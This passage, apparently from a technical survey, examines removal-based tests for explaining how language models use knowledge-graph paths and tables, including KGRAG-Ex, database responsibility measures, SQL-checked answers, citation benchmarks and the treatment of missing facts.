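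Some of this does not apply well to language models. Setting one entry of an adjacency matrix to zero leaves a valid adjacency matrix, but removing a word from a text may leave something unlike the model's usual input. The nodes in the planted shapes are anonymous, whereas a name such as "oligohydramnios" still gives a language model a lot of information after all its edges are removed. A tester can also ignore any node more than three steps from the one a three-layer graph neural network is classifying, because the network cannot use it, but a language model can use any part of its input text.

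*A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a method that only deletes edges can only give explanations that are subgraphs of its input. This limit also applies to language models. A model can go wrong because the graph lacks a fact it needed, and no removal will reveal that. Newer methods also add edges. *ATEX-CF* (2026) describes deletion as still dominant and addition as a complement for cases that deletion does not capture. For graphs whose facts have dates, *From Explanations to Interventions* (Yu and Ha, 2026) also changes a fact's endpoint, relation or time.

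### KGRAG-Ex, from medical articles to an answer

KGRAG-Ex, the system that Balanos and colleagues built, applies removals to a graph that a language model reads as text. It works as follows.

1. The system splits medical articles into chunks, and a language model extracts triples from each chunk. It also assigns every entity a category, such as disease or medication. Each triple keeps a record of the article and chunk it came from.
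2. When a question arrives, a language model picks out the entities in it, and the system matches them to nodes in the graph.
3. The system finds the shortest path between those nodes. If there is none, it falls back on ordinary retrieval without the graph.
4. It converts the path into a short paragraph of text, which becomes part of the context for answering.
5. The model chooses one of four options.
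6. To explain the choice, the system removes one node, edge or triple from the path and has the model answer again.

The graph had 53,411 entities and 133,287 relations. The questions came from MedMCQA, which draws on medical entrance exams, and MMLU, a benchmark that covers 57 subjects.

The test can only remove what the third step puts on the path, and the shortest path is not always the most relevant one. For the question about the baby with missing kidneys, the path ran from the underdeveloped lungs (pulmonary hypoplasia) to the low amniotic fluid (oligohydramnios) through persistent pulmonary hypertension in the newborn, which the question does not mention. The path did not include the kidneys.

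| Removed | What remains of the path | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | pulmonary hypoplasia, is risk factor for, PPHN; PPHN, has risk factor, oligohydramnios | an association |
| the middle node | pulmonary hypoplasia, is risk factor for, (blank); (blank), has risk factor, oligohydramnios | a sequence |
| the label "has risk factor" | pulmonary hypoplasia, is risk factor for, PPHN; PPHN, (blank), oligohydramnios | a sequence |
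| the whole last triple | pulmonary hypoplasia, is risk factor for, PPHN | an association |

The correct answer is "a sequence", so the model was right only in the two middle rows. But the message for users calls PPHN the most important condition for answering the question. A reader would probably take that as support for the answer, even though the model did better without PPHN. Showing the answers with and without PPHN in the input would be safer.

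According to a second message, meant for developers, removing PPHN changed the answer twice and removing oligohydramnios changed it once. These counts match the table if removing a label counts towards both entities it joined. If so, the change attributed to oligohydramnios occurred while it was still in the input.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues made the opposite assumption when they searched for errors. They added one false triple to the neighbourhood of each of 100 facts and guessed that the neighbour with the least influence was the false one. The guess was right 42% or 55% of the time, depending on the type of false triple, compared with about 20% for a random choice. A predictor trained on a large graph has many true facts that can outweigh a false one. The model in KGRAG-Ex read two triples, so there may have been little to outweigh a misleading one.

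The last row of the table shows that removing the whole triple has no effect, although removing only its label, "has risk factor", changes the answer. So the label is a counterfactual set, but a larger set that contains it is not. The one-pass search for a minimal sufficient set assumes that adding parts never undoes an answer, but here it does. The model answers "an association" from the first triple alone, "a sequence" when the two unlabelled names are added, and "an association" again when the label is restored.

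The two removals that changed the answer each left an incomplete statement, while the one that did not change it left a complete statement. The model may have been reacting more to the gap in the text than to the missing information. This pattern could also be due to chance, since the table shows only one answer per removal.

### How often answers changed, where and at what cost

Over all their examples, Balanos and colleagues compared how often each type of removal changed the answer. A sub-path here is a single triple.

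| Dataset | Examples | Node | Edge | Sub-path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 128 | 41 | 30 | 57 |
| MMLU | 37 | 6 | 8 | 23 |

The three counts in each row add up to the number of examples, probably because each example was assigned to the type of removal that influenced it most. Even if that is wrong, the counts are not rates. The 57 does not mean that 57 of 128 triple removals changed an answer, and the table does not show how often a removal made no difference.

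It does suggest that removing a triple usually has more effect than removing a node or an edge, despite the kidney example. The number of triples available to remove doesn't explain this, since a path of $k$ triples has $k+1$ nodes. Balanos and colleagues rank nodes second and edges third. That holds for MedMCQA, but on MMLU edges lead nodes by 8 to 6, a difference too small to mean much.

They also found that removals near the start of the path changed the answer more often than those in the middle or at the end, on both datasets and for every type of removal. They attribute this to the path starting at an entity from the question. But the path also ends at one, so this does not explain why the start should matter more. Another possibility is that the model gives more weight to whatever comes first in the text. A tester could check this by reversing the path before converting it to text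 and seeing whether the effect moves.

The findings on centrality are harder to interpret. Balanos and colleagues ranked the nodes on each path by their number of edges in the full graph, and the edges by betweenness, which measures how many of the graph's shortest paths run through an edge. The nodes and edges whose removal changed the answer clustered at both ends of these rankings, so Balanos and colleagues conclude that well-connected hubs and rare, specific entities both matter. But short paths could produce the same pattern. The path in the kidney example has only two edges, so any edge that changes the answer has either the highest or the lowest betweenness on the path. The pattern would be stronger evidence if the nodes and edges that did not change the answer didn't cluster in the same way.

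The results for categories may also partly reflect how common each category is in the graph. Diseases, symptoms and body parts were most often behind a changed answer, but diseases make up 31% of the graph's entities and symptoms 18%. Body parts are better evidence of a real difference, because they make up only 12% of entities, fewer than treatments (15%), which were not among the top three.

The clearest advantage of KGRAG-Ex is that it needs fewer model calls. It averaged 20 calls per question on MMLU and 19 on MedMCQA, compared with 65 and 61 for the word-based RAG-Ex, which removed five tokens at a time from the retrieved text. The number of tokens fell by less, 48% on MMLU and 40% on MedMCQA. KGRAG-Ex made fewer calls because it had fewer parts to remove, so it did not test anything the model read that was not on the path. Building the graph also takes a model call for every chunk of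 text before any question can be answered.

### Edges that lose an endpoint

When a tester removes a node, each edge attached to it loses an endpoint. Li and colleagues delete these edges. In the KGRAG-Ex example, the edges remain, with a blank in place of the removed node.

Replacing PPHN with a blank still leaves the information that pulmonary hypoplasia and oligohydramnios are each a risk factor for something. A model could guess that the two blanks stand for the same condition, and possibly which one. Deleting the edges avoids this but also removes two relations, so the tester learns less about what caused a change. Joining the neighbours would be worse than either, because it would add a relation that the graph never contained.

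A search can also try to avoid such edges in the first place. Wang and colleagues, whose method compares the text of the full and reduced graphs, give each node and edge a mask $m$ between 0 for removed and 1 for kept. They then add this penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e=(u,v)} \left(m_e - \frac{w_u m_u + w_v m_v}{w_u + w_v}\right)^2,$$

where the weights $w_u$ and $w_v$ depend on the types of the two nodes. The aim is to prevent isolated nodes and edges. Suppose the weights are equal, one endpoint stays and the other goes. The average of their masks is 0.5, so the squared term is 0.25 whether the edge stays or goes. The penalty therefore does not settle what happens to the edge. It makes separating two linked nodes costly, which pushes the search towards removing neighbours together, and a tester who wants to know about one node in particular will find that unhelpful.

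### Several names for one entity

An entity with several nodes, like Dr. Watson in the story graphs, can look unimportant because removing one node leaves in place the facts attached to the others. The Ada Renn graph has the same kind of redundancy, but here the extraction step created it.

To merge duplicate nodes, Li and colleagues link any two nodes that have the same type and whose names have similar enough vectors. They then merge each group of linked nodes into the node with the most edges. Two nodes that aren't similar enough to be linked directly can still be merged if a chain of links connects them.

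Merging too much is a risk in medicine. "Type 1 diabetes" and "type 2 diabetes" have the same entity type and nearly the same name. If the threshold is too low, the two nodes are merged, and removing the merged node deletes facts about both diseases. Any triple that relates the two diseases to each other is lost earlier, during merging, because the procedure drops edges from a merged node to itself.

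Merging also changes the input before the test begins. Li and colleagues take their baseline answer from the merged graph, and that answer may differ from the one the user originally received. A tester can avoid this by leaving the graph as it is and removing all of an entity's names together. The full input is then the same one that produced the user's answer, and a wrong grouping affects only the removals that use it.

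### Removing before or after retrieval

Li and colleagues fetch a subgraph once, then use it with one part missing in each later run. Balanos and colleagues also fix the path before removing anything from it. They use the paragraph made from the path both to guide document fetching and as context for the answer, but they do not say whether the system fetches documents again after each removal. If it does, removing a node could change the answer by bringing in a different document, and the node's measured effect would include the document's effect.

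The problem is larger if the removal comes before retrieval. Suppose a tester deleted PPHN from the stored graph. KGRAG-Ex would search for the next shortest path from pulmonary hypoplasia to oligohydramnios, and the model would receive facts that were not in the first run. Comparing the two runs would show how the whole system behaves without PPHN, which someone maintaining the database may want to know, but it would not isolate how the model used PPHN in the first run.

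In *Why Neighborhoods Matter*, Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz (2026) tested such removals on agents, which are language models that search a graph themselves, moving from entity to entity, before they answer and cite their evidence. The graph had 1,815 entities. They used 25 questions, after dropping five that the model answered correctly without the graph. For each question, they deleted entities from the stored graph and started a new agent.

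The basic agent visited about twelve entities per question and cited two. It answered 19 of the 25 questions correctly with the full graph, but only 9 after Terrenzi and colleagues deleted the entities it had cited. As a control, they deleted the same amount of uncited material at random, and the agent answered 21 correctly on average. So the drop came from losing the cited entities, not from general damage to the graph.

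Random deletion, the control, changed 31% of the agent's answers, so the 76% that changed without the cited entities overstates how much those entities mattered. Three of the 9 correct answers had been wrong before the cited entities were deleted, as in the kidney example. Random deletion also corrected three answers on average, so these corrections do not show that the agent had cited misleading evidence.

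Six of the 19 originally correct answers stayed correct after the cited entities were removed. This shows that the cited entities were not necessary for those answers, since the agent could reach them another way, although Terrenzi and colleagues take it as a sign that the citations are not sufficient. Testing sufficiency requires keeping only the cited entities, which they also did. The basic agent then answered 17 questions correctly. Two other agents worked under stricter rules. The one that had to show it had visited what it cited fell from 18 correct answers to 6, and the one that had to submit its evidence before answering fell from 20 to 7.

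Those falls do not prove that the cited text was insufficient, because deleting every other entity also deletes the routes an agent would follow to find the cited ones. When Terrenzi and colleagues kept all the entities and links and blocked only the text attached to uncited entities, the stricter agents recovered to 16 and 15. Removing entities before retrieval therefore tests both whether an agent can find the evidence and whether it can use it.

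Terrenzi and colleagues also took the entities that an agent had visited but not cited, and compared deleting them with leaving them in the graph but hiding their text and other details. The stricter agents did slightly worse with hiding, getting 13 and 15 questions right instead of 15 and 17, while the basic agent got one more right with hiding than with deletion. A simpler system that retrieves from the graph in a single step got 10 right with the details hidden and 14 with the entities deleted. With 25 questions these gaps are weak evidence, but most of them are consistent with the kidney example, where a broken triple had more effect than a missing one. They suggest that hiding did extra harm because it also removed the entities' descriptive details. But deletion removes those details too, so the difference, if real, must have another cause.

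## Removing rows, columns and cells from a table

As with graphs, deleting an entity from a table is a different test from hiding its details. Deleting Corin's row from the supplier table removes Corin as a candidate, while deleting only the price in that row leaves Corin as a candidate with an unknown price.

### What each removal does to the supplier table

Here is the table again. The question is which supplier is cheapest among those that deliver within 10 days.

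| Supplier | Price | Delivery days |
|---|---|---|
| Arden | 40 | 7 |
| Birk | 35 | 14 |
| Corin | 45 | 9 |

The next table gives the correct answer after various removals, on the assumption that a missing value could have been anything.

| Removed | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| nothing | Arden |
| Arden's row | Corin |
| Birk's row | Arden |
| Corin's row | Arden |
| the delivery column | cannot tell |
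| the price column | cannot tell (Arden or Corin) |
| Corin's price | cannot tell (Arden or Corin) |
| Corin's delivery time | Arden |
| Birk's delivery time | cannot tell (Arden or Birk) |

In a table with one supplier per row, removing a row tests whether the model's answer depends on that supplier being in the table. Removing a column tests whether the answer depends on one kind of fact about all the suppliers, and removing a cell tests whether it depends on one fact about one supplier.

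Without the delivery column, the table has no data for checking the condition "within 10 days". A careful model would point this out. Another might ignore the condition and name Birk, the cheapest supplier overall. The output changes in both cases, but the change partly reflects how the model handles a question that the table can no longer answer.

Removing Corin's row does not change the correct answer, Arden. Yet with the full table, a correct procedure has to check Corin's price, because Arden is the cheapest fast supplier only if Corin costs more. Removing only that price makes the answer uncertain. So removing one cell can matter even when removing its whole row does not. Similarly, in the medical path from KGRAG-Ex, removing a triple's label changed the answer, but removing the whole triple did not.

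An unchanged answer after a row is removed therefore does not show that the model ignored the row. But Corin's delivery time is unnecessary, because at a price of 45 Corin loses to Arden no matter how fast it delivers. A program that checks suppliers in order of price would stop before reaching Corin.

### Running the question as a database query

Tables have a further advantage for removal tests. A tester can often write the question as a query in SQL, the standard language for databases:

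```sql
SELECT supplier FROM suppliers
WHERE delivery_days <= 10
ORDER BY price LIMIT 1;
```

This query keeps the rows within the limit, sorts them by price and returns the first supplier. Running it on an edited table gives the correct answer for that table, so the tester can check the model's answer after every removal. If the input were prose, a person would usually have to work out the new answer each time.

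Gupta, Bhat and colleagues (2021), in *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?*, also set the expected result of each removal in advance, but used a rule instead of a query. They tested RoBERTa, an earlier language model, on deciding whether a table supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither. One table describes the album *Breakfast in America*, and its genre and length rows together support the statement that it is a 46-minute pop album. The model should answer "neither" if either of these rows is removed, and keep its original answer if an irrelevant row is removed. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model ignored relevant parts of the tables.

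The statement that *Breakfast in America* is a pop album lasting 56 minutes contradicts the table's length row, and still does after the genre row is removed. A rule that expects "neither" whenever a relevant row is removed would give the wrong answer here if someone counted both rows as relevant. A query that checks the statement against the edited table avoids this mistake.

*Learning to Reduce* (2024) removes rows and columns one by one and reruns the SQL query after each removal. If the query still produces an answer, presumably the same one, the method labels the removed part irrelevant. It then uses these labels to train a model that shortens tables. On the supplier table, it would label Corin's row irrelevant. That is reasonable for shortening the table, because the query returns Arden from Arden's row alone, but it would be a poor guide to what a model has to read in the full table.

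The query is an imperfect substitute for a correct reader. If the delivery column is missing, the query fails with an error, so the tester has to decide in advance that "cannot tell" is the right answer in that case. If Birk's delivery time is blank, standard SQL skips Birk and returns Arden, although a careful reader would be unsure.

### Comparing the model's answer with the correct one

There are four possible outcomes once the tester knows both answers before and after a removal.

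| | Correct answer changes | Correct answer stays |
|---|---|---|
| **Model's answer changes** | The model's answer depended on the part, as it should have. | The model's answer depended on something that should not have mattered. |
| **Model's answer stays** | The model failed to respond to a change that mattered. | The removal shows no dependence, but the model may have read the part. |

If removing Arden's row changes the model's answer to Corin, the model agrees with the query. If the answer changes to Birk instead, it still depended on Arden's row, but the model failed to apply the delivery limit. Recording only that both the model's and the query's answers changed would not distinguish these two cases.

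Suppose the model wrongly answered "Birk" for the full table, when the correct answer was "Arden". Removing Birk's row changes the model's answer to "Arden". This suggests that the model was comparing prices without applying the limit.

A model's answer can also change for reasons unrelated to the removed facts. *The Power of Order* (2026) describes how reordering a table can mislead a language model. In one example about match attendance, the model's attention moved from the row with the right figure to rows about unrelated sports leagues. Deleting a row moves the later rows up, just as deleting a document moves the later documents up in RAGE. A tester who sees an unexpected change should therefore try reordering the full table before attributing the change to the missing facts.

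If the model still answers "Arden" without Arden's row, it must have got the name elsewhere, perhaps from another part of the prompt. With real companies, it might have used stored knowledge. In *The Table Says Otherwise*, Wang and Liu (2026) looked for this kind of failure by changing values instead of removing them. They replaced facts in a football database, such as players' birth dates and clubs' home countries, with false but consistent ones. A program then computed the correct answer and its supporting rows for 214 questions on each version of the database.

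For questions about a single row, GPT-5.4-Mini was equally accurate on both versions. Its accuracy on the altered version was 10.13 points lower when a question required linking tables, and 18.92 points lower when it also required steps such as ordering transfers by date. Wang and Liu attribute such gaps to models relying on familiar facts, and they found explanations in which models did this. The gaps alone don't prove it, because a wrong answer on the altered table might be the old answer or a new mistake. Testers need to record the answers as well as the accuracy scores to tell which it was.

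Removing Corin's row should change neither answer. That result would be consistent with a model that compared Corin's price with Arden's, but also with one that didn't use Corin's price at all. Lowering Corin's price to 38 would distinguish the two cases, because Corin would then be the correct answer.

### Causes and responsibility in databases

Database researchers asked which rows explain a query's answer long before people asked similar questions about language models. They call the record of the rows from which a query derived an answer the answer's provenance, or lineage. Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2010) argue in *The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers* that this record is only a first step.

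Their example is a query for the genres of all films by directors named Burton. Someone thinking of Tim Burton would expect "Horror" and "Fantasy" but might be surprised by "Musical" and "Music". The lineage of these two answers has 137 rows, too many to be much of an explanation. Meliou and colleagues therefore define two kinds of cause:

- A row is a counterfactual cause of an answer if removing that row alone makes the answer disappear.
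- A row $t$ is an actual cause if there is a set $\Gamma$ of other rows, called a contingency, such that the answer survives the removal of $\Gamma$ but disappears when $t$ goes too.

The responsibility of a cause is

$$\rho_t = \frac{1}{1 + \min_{\Gamma} |\Gamma|},$$

where the minimum is over all contingencies for $t$. A counterfactual cause needs no contingency, so its responsibility is 1. A row that is not a cause has a responsibility of 0.

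Another question about the supplier table is whether any supplier delivers within 10 days. The answer is yes, and Arden's and Corin's rows both support it. Removing either row alone doesn't change the answer. But once Corin's row is gone, removing Arden's changes the answer to no, so Arden's row is an actual cause with a contingency of one row. Its responsibility is $1/(1+1) = 1/2$, and Corin's is the same. Birk's row has a responsibility of 0. Leave-one-out scores would be 0 for all three rows.

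The user can also declare some rows fixed, so that they cannot be causes or belong to a contingency. If Corin's row is fixed, the answer is yes whether or not Arden's row is removed, so Arden's row is no longer a cause. It is still in the lineage, so a row can support an answer without being a cause of it.

The rows for the film *Sweeney Todd* and three directors named Burton had the highest responsibility for the "Musical" answer, at 1/3 each. The row for the film *Manon Lescaut*, by Humphrey Burton, scored 1/5. The three directors at the top of the list show the user that the query was ambiguous, which is a more useful explanation than a list of obscure films.

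If adding rows never undoes an answer, a row's responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal counterfactual set that contains it. In the Ada Renn graph, the minimal counterfactual sets were {1, 3} and {2, 3}, so all three triples have a responsibility of 1/2. Their Shapley values, by contrast, were 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. Responsibility measures how many other parts must be removed before a part becomes decisive, so triple 3 does not score higher for supporting the answer by itself.

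Meliou and colleagues prove that finding all the causes is fast for conjunctive queries, which select and link rows using conditions joined by "and". Computing responsibility is fast for some of these queries and NP-hard for others. *Query-Answer Causality in Databases* (2015) reports that, for queries that combine several conjunctive queries with "or", deciding whether a row is a cause is tractable, but deciding whether its responsibility exceeds a given bound is NP-complete.

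These results depend on knowing the query, and a language model has no such formula. But a tester can analyse the query first and use the result to choose what to remove from the table when testing the model. For the question about any supplier within 10 days, the causes of the query's answer suggest removing Arden's and Corin's rows together, a combination that a tester removing one row at a time would miss.

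### Totals, averages, maxima and counts

Conjunctive queries do not include calculations over many rows, such as totals. Four such questions about the supplier table give quite different patterns.

| Question | Full table | Without Arden | Without Birk | Without Corin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total of the prices | 120 | 80 | 85 | 75 |
| Average price | 40 | 40 | 42.5 | 37.5 |
| Highest price | 45 | 45 | 45 | 40 |
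| Number delivering within 10 days | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Removing any row changes the total. If the tester only checks whether the answer changed, each row counts as a counterfactual cause with a responsibility of 1. The same would be true in a table with a thousand suppliers, as long as no price is 0, so this explanation is almost uninformative. The size of the change is more informative, and for a total it equals the value in the removed row.

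Arden's price equals the average, so removing Arden's row leaves the average at 40. Arden therefore scores 0 on the test, even though a correct calculation uses its price as much as any other.

Corin's row is the only one whose removal changes the highest price from 45. Removing Arden's or Birk's row doesn't do so under any contingency, because the answer is 45 whenever Corin's row is present and lower whenever it is absent. But a reader still has to check the other rows to know that no price is higher than 45. Removing those rows can't show that they matter in this way, because a removal can't introduce a higher price. To show that, the tester would have to raise another price above 45 or add a more expensive supplier.

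When a question involves a count, a row's importance depends on how the question uses the count. Suppose $k$ rows qualify and the question is whether at least $m$ do. Removing $k - m + 1$ of them changes the answer to no, so each has a responsibility of $1/(k - m + 1)$. If 50 suppliers deliver on time, each has a responsibility of 1/50 when the question is whether any supplier does, and 1 when it is whether at least 50 do. A tester who removes one row at a time would find no decisive rows for the first question and 50 for the second.

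### Few studies remove table parts to explain an answer

Studies that explain a language model's answer about a table by removing parts of the table are hard to find. Researchers more often edit tables to measure how much accuracy drops across a benchmark. For example, *FREB-TQA* (2024) removes the relevant cells or the entire table, and *Exploring the Robustness of Language Models for Tabular Question Answering* (2024) replaces cell values.

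The closest method is *TabSHAP* (Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi, 2026), which explains classifications of single rows. The paper fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to use 14 facts about a person to predict whether they earn more than $50,000, and 13 clinical measurements to predict whether a patient has heart disease. The input is a string such as "age:50 workclass:private". TabSHAP removes a field's name and value together, because deleting only the "5" from "50" would create a false age.

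1. Record the probability that the model gives to each class for the full row.
2. Remove each field alone, then remove random sets of fields, for up to 800 reduced rows in total.
3. For each reduced row, compute how similar the class probabilities are to the original ones, on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. Score each field by the average similarity when it is present minus the average when it is absent.
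5. Subtract the lowest score from all the scores and rescale them to add up to 1.

For a row with 14 fields, 800 reduced rows cover about 5% of the possible subsets. Chaudhary and colleagues report that removing fields in order of their TabSHAP scores lowered the model's confidence in its prediction faster than removing them at random or by their ranking in XGBoost, a standard non-language model for tables. The TabSHAP and XGBoost rankings correlated at about 0.65 on the income data. The language model gave more weight to descriptive fields such as occupation, while XGBoost relied more on exact numbers such as hours worked per week.

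The last step of TabSHAP can hide redundancy. On the Ada Renn graph, triples 1 and 2 would tie for the lowest score, so the subtraction would reduce both to 0. Triple 3 would get all the credit, and the explanation would omit the second route to "France". Classifying one row also avoids most of the difficulty of the supplier question, because there are no other rows to compare and removing a cell is the same as removing a column.

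### Naming supporting cells without removing any

Other methods identify the cells behind an answer without a removal test. *Interpretable LLM-based Table Question Answering* (Nguyen, Brugere and colleagues, 2024) describes one called Plan-of-SQLs (POS), in which a program produces the answer. A language model divides the question into small steps, each with at most one condition, and turns each step into an SQL command. The system runs the commands in order and highlights the rows, columns and cells that each one uses. For the supplier question, POS could first keep the rows with a delivery time of at most 10 days and then pick the lowest price. The first step would highlight Corin's row, so the trace would include a check that row removal misses.

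Nguyen and colleagues asked 32 computer science students to predict a system's answer given only the table, the question and the system's explanation. The students were right 93.00% of the time with POS, compared with 83.68% to 86.50% for three other methods. With GPT-4o-mini as the language model, POS answered 82.70% of questions correctly on TabFact, a set of true-or-false statements about tables, and 59.32% on the harder WikiTQ.

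The POS paper describes its explanations as completely faithful because the steps shown are the ones that produce the answer. This is a strong advantage, but it applies to the SQL and not to the language model's choice of steps. Most of POS's errors came from the plan, which sometimes omitted a necessary condition, and the highlighted cells do not explain why. When a command fails, the language model answers the question directly, and the guarantee does not cover that answer. This happened for 3.16% of TabFact questions and 13.58% of WikiTQ questions. POS also cannot explain an answer that another model has already given by reading the table directly.

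*TRACEBACK* (Anvekar, Park and colleagues, 2026) starts from an existing answer. It prompts a language model in several steps to select the relevant columns, filter the rows, split the question into smaller ones, find the cells that answer each of these, and match those cells to phrases in the answer. The aim is to find a "minimal yet sufficient" set of cells, including cells that are needed for the reasoning but aren't mentioned in the answer.

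They compared the results with human labels on about 1,500 examples from three datasets. Precision is the share of cells the method identified that are also in the labels, and recall is the share of labelled cells that the method identified.

| Dataset | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| ToTTo (Wikipedia tables) | 74.20% | 67.05% |
| FetaQA (Wikipedia tables) | 89.81% | 78.84% |
| AITQA (airline reports) | 52.37% | 95.22% |

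These scores are mostly much higher than those of the alternatives, although precision on AITQA rose to 86.33% when Anvekar and colleagues left out the stage that shortens the table. But "sufficient" here means that the cells justify the answer to a person, and nobody ran the original model on those cells alone. In a removal test, Arden's row can be sufficient by itself, because a model given only that row would answer "Arden". The row does not justify the answer, though, because a reader could not tell from it that Arden is the cheapest.

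More fundamentally, TraceBack takes the table, the question and the answer as inputs, but not the model that gave the answer. If two models answered "Arden" for different reasons, TraceBack's explanations could not reflect the difference.

One of the alternatives in the comparison used a model's internals, combining gradients and attention into a score for each cell. Its precision on ToTTo was only 42.70%. That is poor for finding supporting cells, but some of the cells counted as errors may have influenced the model without supporting the answer.

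Asking a model to cite its own evidence has a similar problem. Alqurnawi, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *VITAB-A*, gave models a table, a question and the correct answer, and asked for the coordinates of the supporting cells. They used 200 tables in each of three formats. These are the averages for four small models with about 4 billion parameters each, over three styles of prompt:

| Format | Questions answered correctly | Cells cited correctly |
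|---|---|---|
| Markdown | 55.08% | 25.55% |
| JSON | 55.16% | 0.88% |
| Image | 48.66% | 33.89% |

In Markdown, the models identified the right row 71.63% of the time but the right column only 30.03% of the time. Alqurnawi and colleagues conclude that answering and citing are separate abilities. The JSON result supports this especially well, because the models answered as many questions correctly as in Markdown but almost never gave the right coordinates. They were probably using cells whose positions they could not state. Larger models may well cite better, but a correct citation would still not show that the cell influenced the answer.

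The supplier table without Birk's row illustrates the difference. A model that ignores delivery times would answer "Arden" because 40 is less than 45. That answer is correct, and a good citation would include Arden's delivery time of 7 days, since it supports the answer. If the tester removes the delivery column and the model still answers "Arden" without noting that the delivery times are missing, the tester has reason to doubt that the delivery time affected the answer.

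## Deleting, blanking or replacing a part

A tester can remove Corin's price from the supplier table by deleting the whole row, emptying the cell, writing "unknown" or entering a different number. The model receives only the edited table, so it treats the gap or the new value as part of the data. Each edit gives it different information, and some change the correct answer.

### Unknown or false

Suppose the tester asks whether Ada Renn was born in Belgium. The full graph gives her birthplace as France, so the answer is no. The tester then removes every triple about her. Under the open-world assumption, a fact missing from the data is unknown, so the answer becomes "cannot tell". Under the closed-world assumption, a missing fact is false, so the answer is still no.

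A model that reads the graph as complete may answer "no" both times for different reasons. It may rule out Belgium at first because the graph gives France as her country of birth, and after the removal because the graph doesn't mention Belgium. A tester who sees the same answer twice would wrongly conclude that the triples had no influence. This can't happen if the question is whether she was born in France, because removing the triples changes the correct answer from "yes" whether or not the graph is assumed to be complete.

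The right assumption depends on how complete the data is. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, give the example of someone asking whether any paper at a conference had "calibrated retrieval" in its title. None of the listed titles contains the phrase. The answer is no if the list is the official index of the whole conference, but unknown if the list contains the top 20 results of a keyword search.

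They tested three models on 2,500 pairs of inputs that differed only in what the record covered. Without instructions about missing facts, Qwen3.5-9B wrongly answered "no" in 37% of the cases where the answer was unknown, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 41% and Gemma-4-12B in 76%. The opposite mistake was rarer, at 22%, 12% and 1%, in the same order. The models did worst when only the type of source implied that a record was partial, answering correctly 25%, 13% and 0% of the time. Retrieval-augmented generation often creates this situation, because the model receives search results without being told what they leave out.

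Stating the rule in the prompt helps, but not reliably. It reduced wrong "no" answers for all three models, but Claude Haiku 4.5's wrong "unknown" answers rose from 12% to 20%. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) always states the rule. In one case, a record shows that a software service passed its tests but does not mention the approval it also needs. Each case has three versions, which treat missing facts as all unknown, all false, or false only for listed types of fact. In the 192 cases where the rule could affect the answer, Llama 4 Scout got all three versions right 18% of the time and Llama 4 Maverick 99%.

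When the prompt declared the relevant type of fact complete, Mistral Medium 3.5 still often answered "unknown" and was right in only 57% of cases. This is the opposite of the main error Min and colleagues found, so a tester can't assume all models treat a gap in the same way. To check how a model treats one, the tester can ask it about a fact that was never in the data. The tester can also state in the prompt whether the data is complete, as long as the same sentence appears in both runs.

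Some systems do not allow "cannot tell" as an answer. Abdallah, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2026) write in *Leveraging LLM-GNN Integration for Open-World Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs* that traditional question answering over knowledge graphs assumes the answer must be in the graph. A model that follows this assumption has to name some entity even after the tester has removed the right one.

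### Seven edits to one row

With the full table, the cheapest supplier within 10 days is Arden at 40, and Corin costs 45. These are seven ways to edit Corin's row.

| Edit | What the table now implies about Corin | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| delete the row | nothing, or that there is no such supplier | Arden |
| empty the price cell | its price is missing for some reason | cannot tell |
| write "unknown" | it has a price that nobody recorded | cannot tell |
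| write "not applicable" | it has no price, perhaps because it stopped selling the product | Arden |
| write 0 | it charges nothing | Corin |
| write 38 | it is cheaper than Arden | Corin |
| write 60 | it is more expensive than Arden | Arden |

An empty cell is the most ambiguous of these, because a reader could take it to mean unknown, not applicable or even zero. *NANO* (2026), a paper on neural networks for tables, gives "not applicable" its own representation and also uses the other columns that explain why the field does not apply. A tester can make the same distinction by writing out which kind of gap it is.

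A substituted value is clear, but the result depends on which value is chosen. A tester who tried only 60 would see no change and might conclude that Corin's price was irrelevant. The advantage is that the tester can predict what the new answer should be. *Understanding Large Language Model Behaviors through Interactive Counterfactual Generation and Analysis* (Cheng, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with LLM Analyzer, a tool for testing edited versions of a text. GPT-3.5 had chosen the drug nitrofurantoin for a patient who was 22 weeks pregnant. In the paper's scenario the drug is unsuitable at 38 weeks, and when 22 was changed to 38, the model mostly stopped choosing it. Deleting the phrase containing the number would have shown less clearly that the model used the number itself.

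Models also seem to notice a gap more easily when it is marked than when the text is deleted without a trace. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models a document and a copy that lacked about a tenth of its lines, and asked which lines were gone. This was not a removal test, since the models saw both versions, and newer models may do better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 66.9% when the lines were deleted, 81.3% when ten underscores stood in each gap and 83.3% when a marker read "missing line". Two other models improved in the same order. Deletion is therefore better for testing what a model answers when a fact is absent, and a marker is better for testing how it handles a known gap.

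### The objection from unusual inputs

A common objection to removal tests has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Removing parts can produce an input unlike the model's training data.
2. Models can behave erratically on such inputs.
3. So a changed answer may reflect the oddity of the input and not the loss of information.

Much of the early evidence came from image classifiers. Testers can't remove pixels from a photograph, so they usually black them out, but few training images contain black squares. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a classifier correctly labels "tumor". When they black out irrelevant areas, the label changes to "healthy" although the tumour is still visible.

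Hooker and colleagues (2019) addressed this problem with ROAR, which retrains the model on masked inputs so that they are no longer unusual. Sridhar and colleagues cite this work as evidence that small changes in how features are masked can yield very different explanations. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) noted in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that evaluations of explanations typically deleted words or replaced them with fixed values. They argued for edited inputs that resemble the training data, and their solution also involved training on edited inputs.

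Jain and colleagues (2022) studied what they called missingness bias. They found that masking doesn't just add random errors, but pushes a model's predictions towards particular classes. Importance scores from strongly biased models also failed standard checks. To measure the bias, they compared how often a model chooses each class $c$ on edited and on full inputs:

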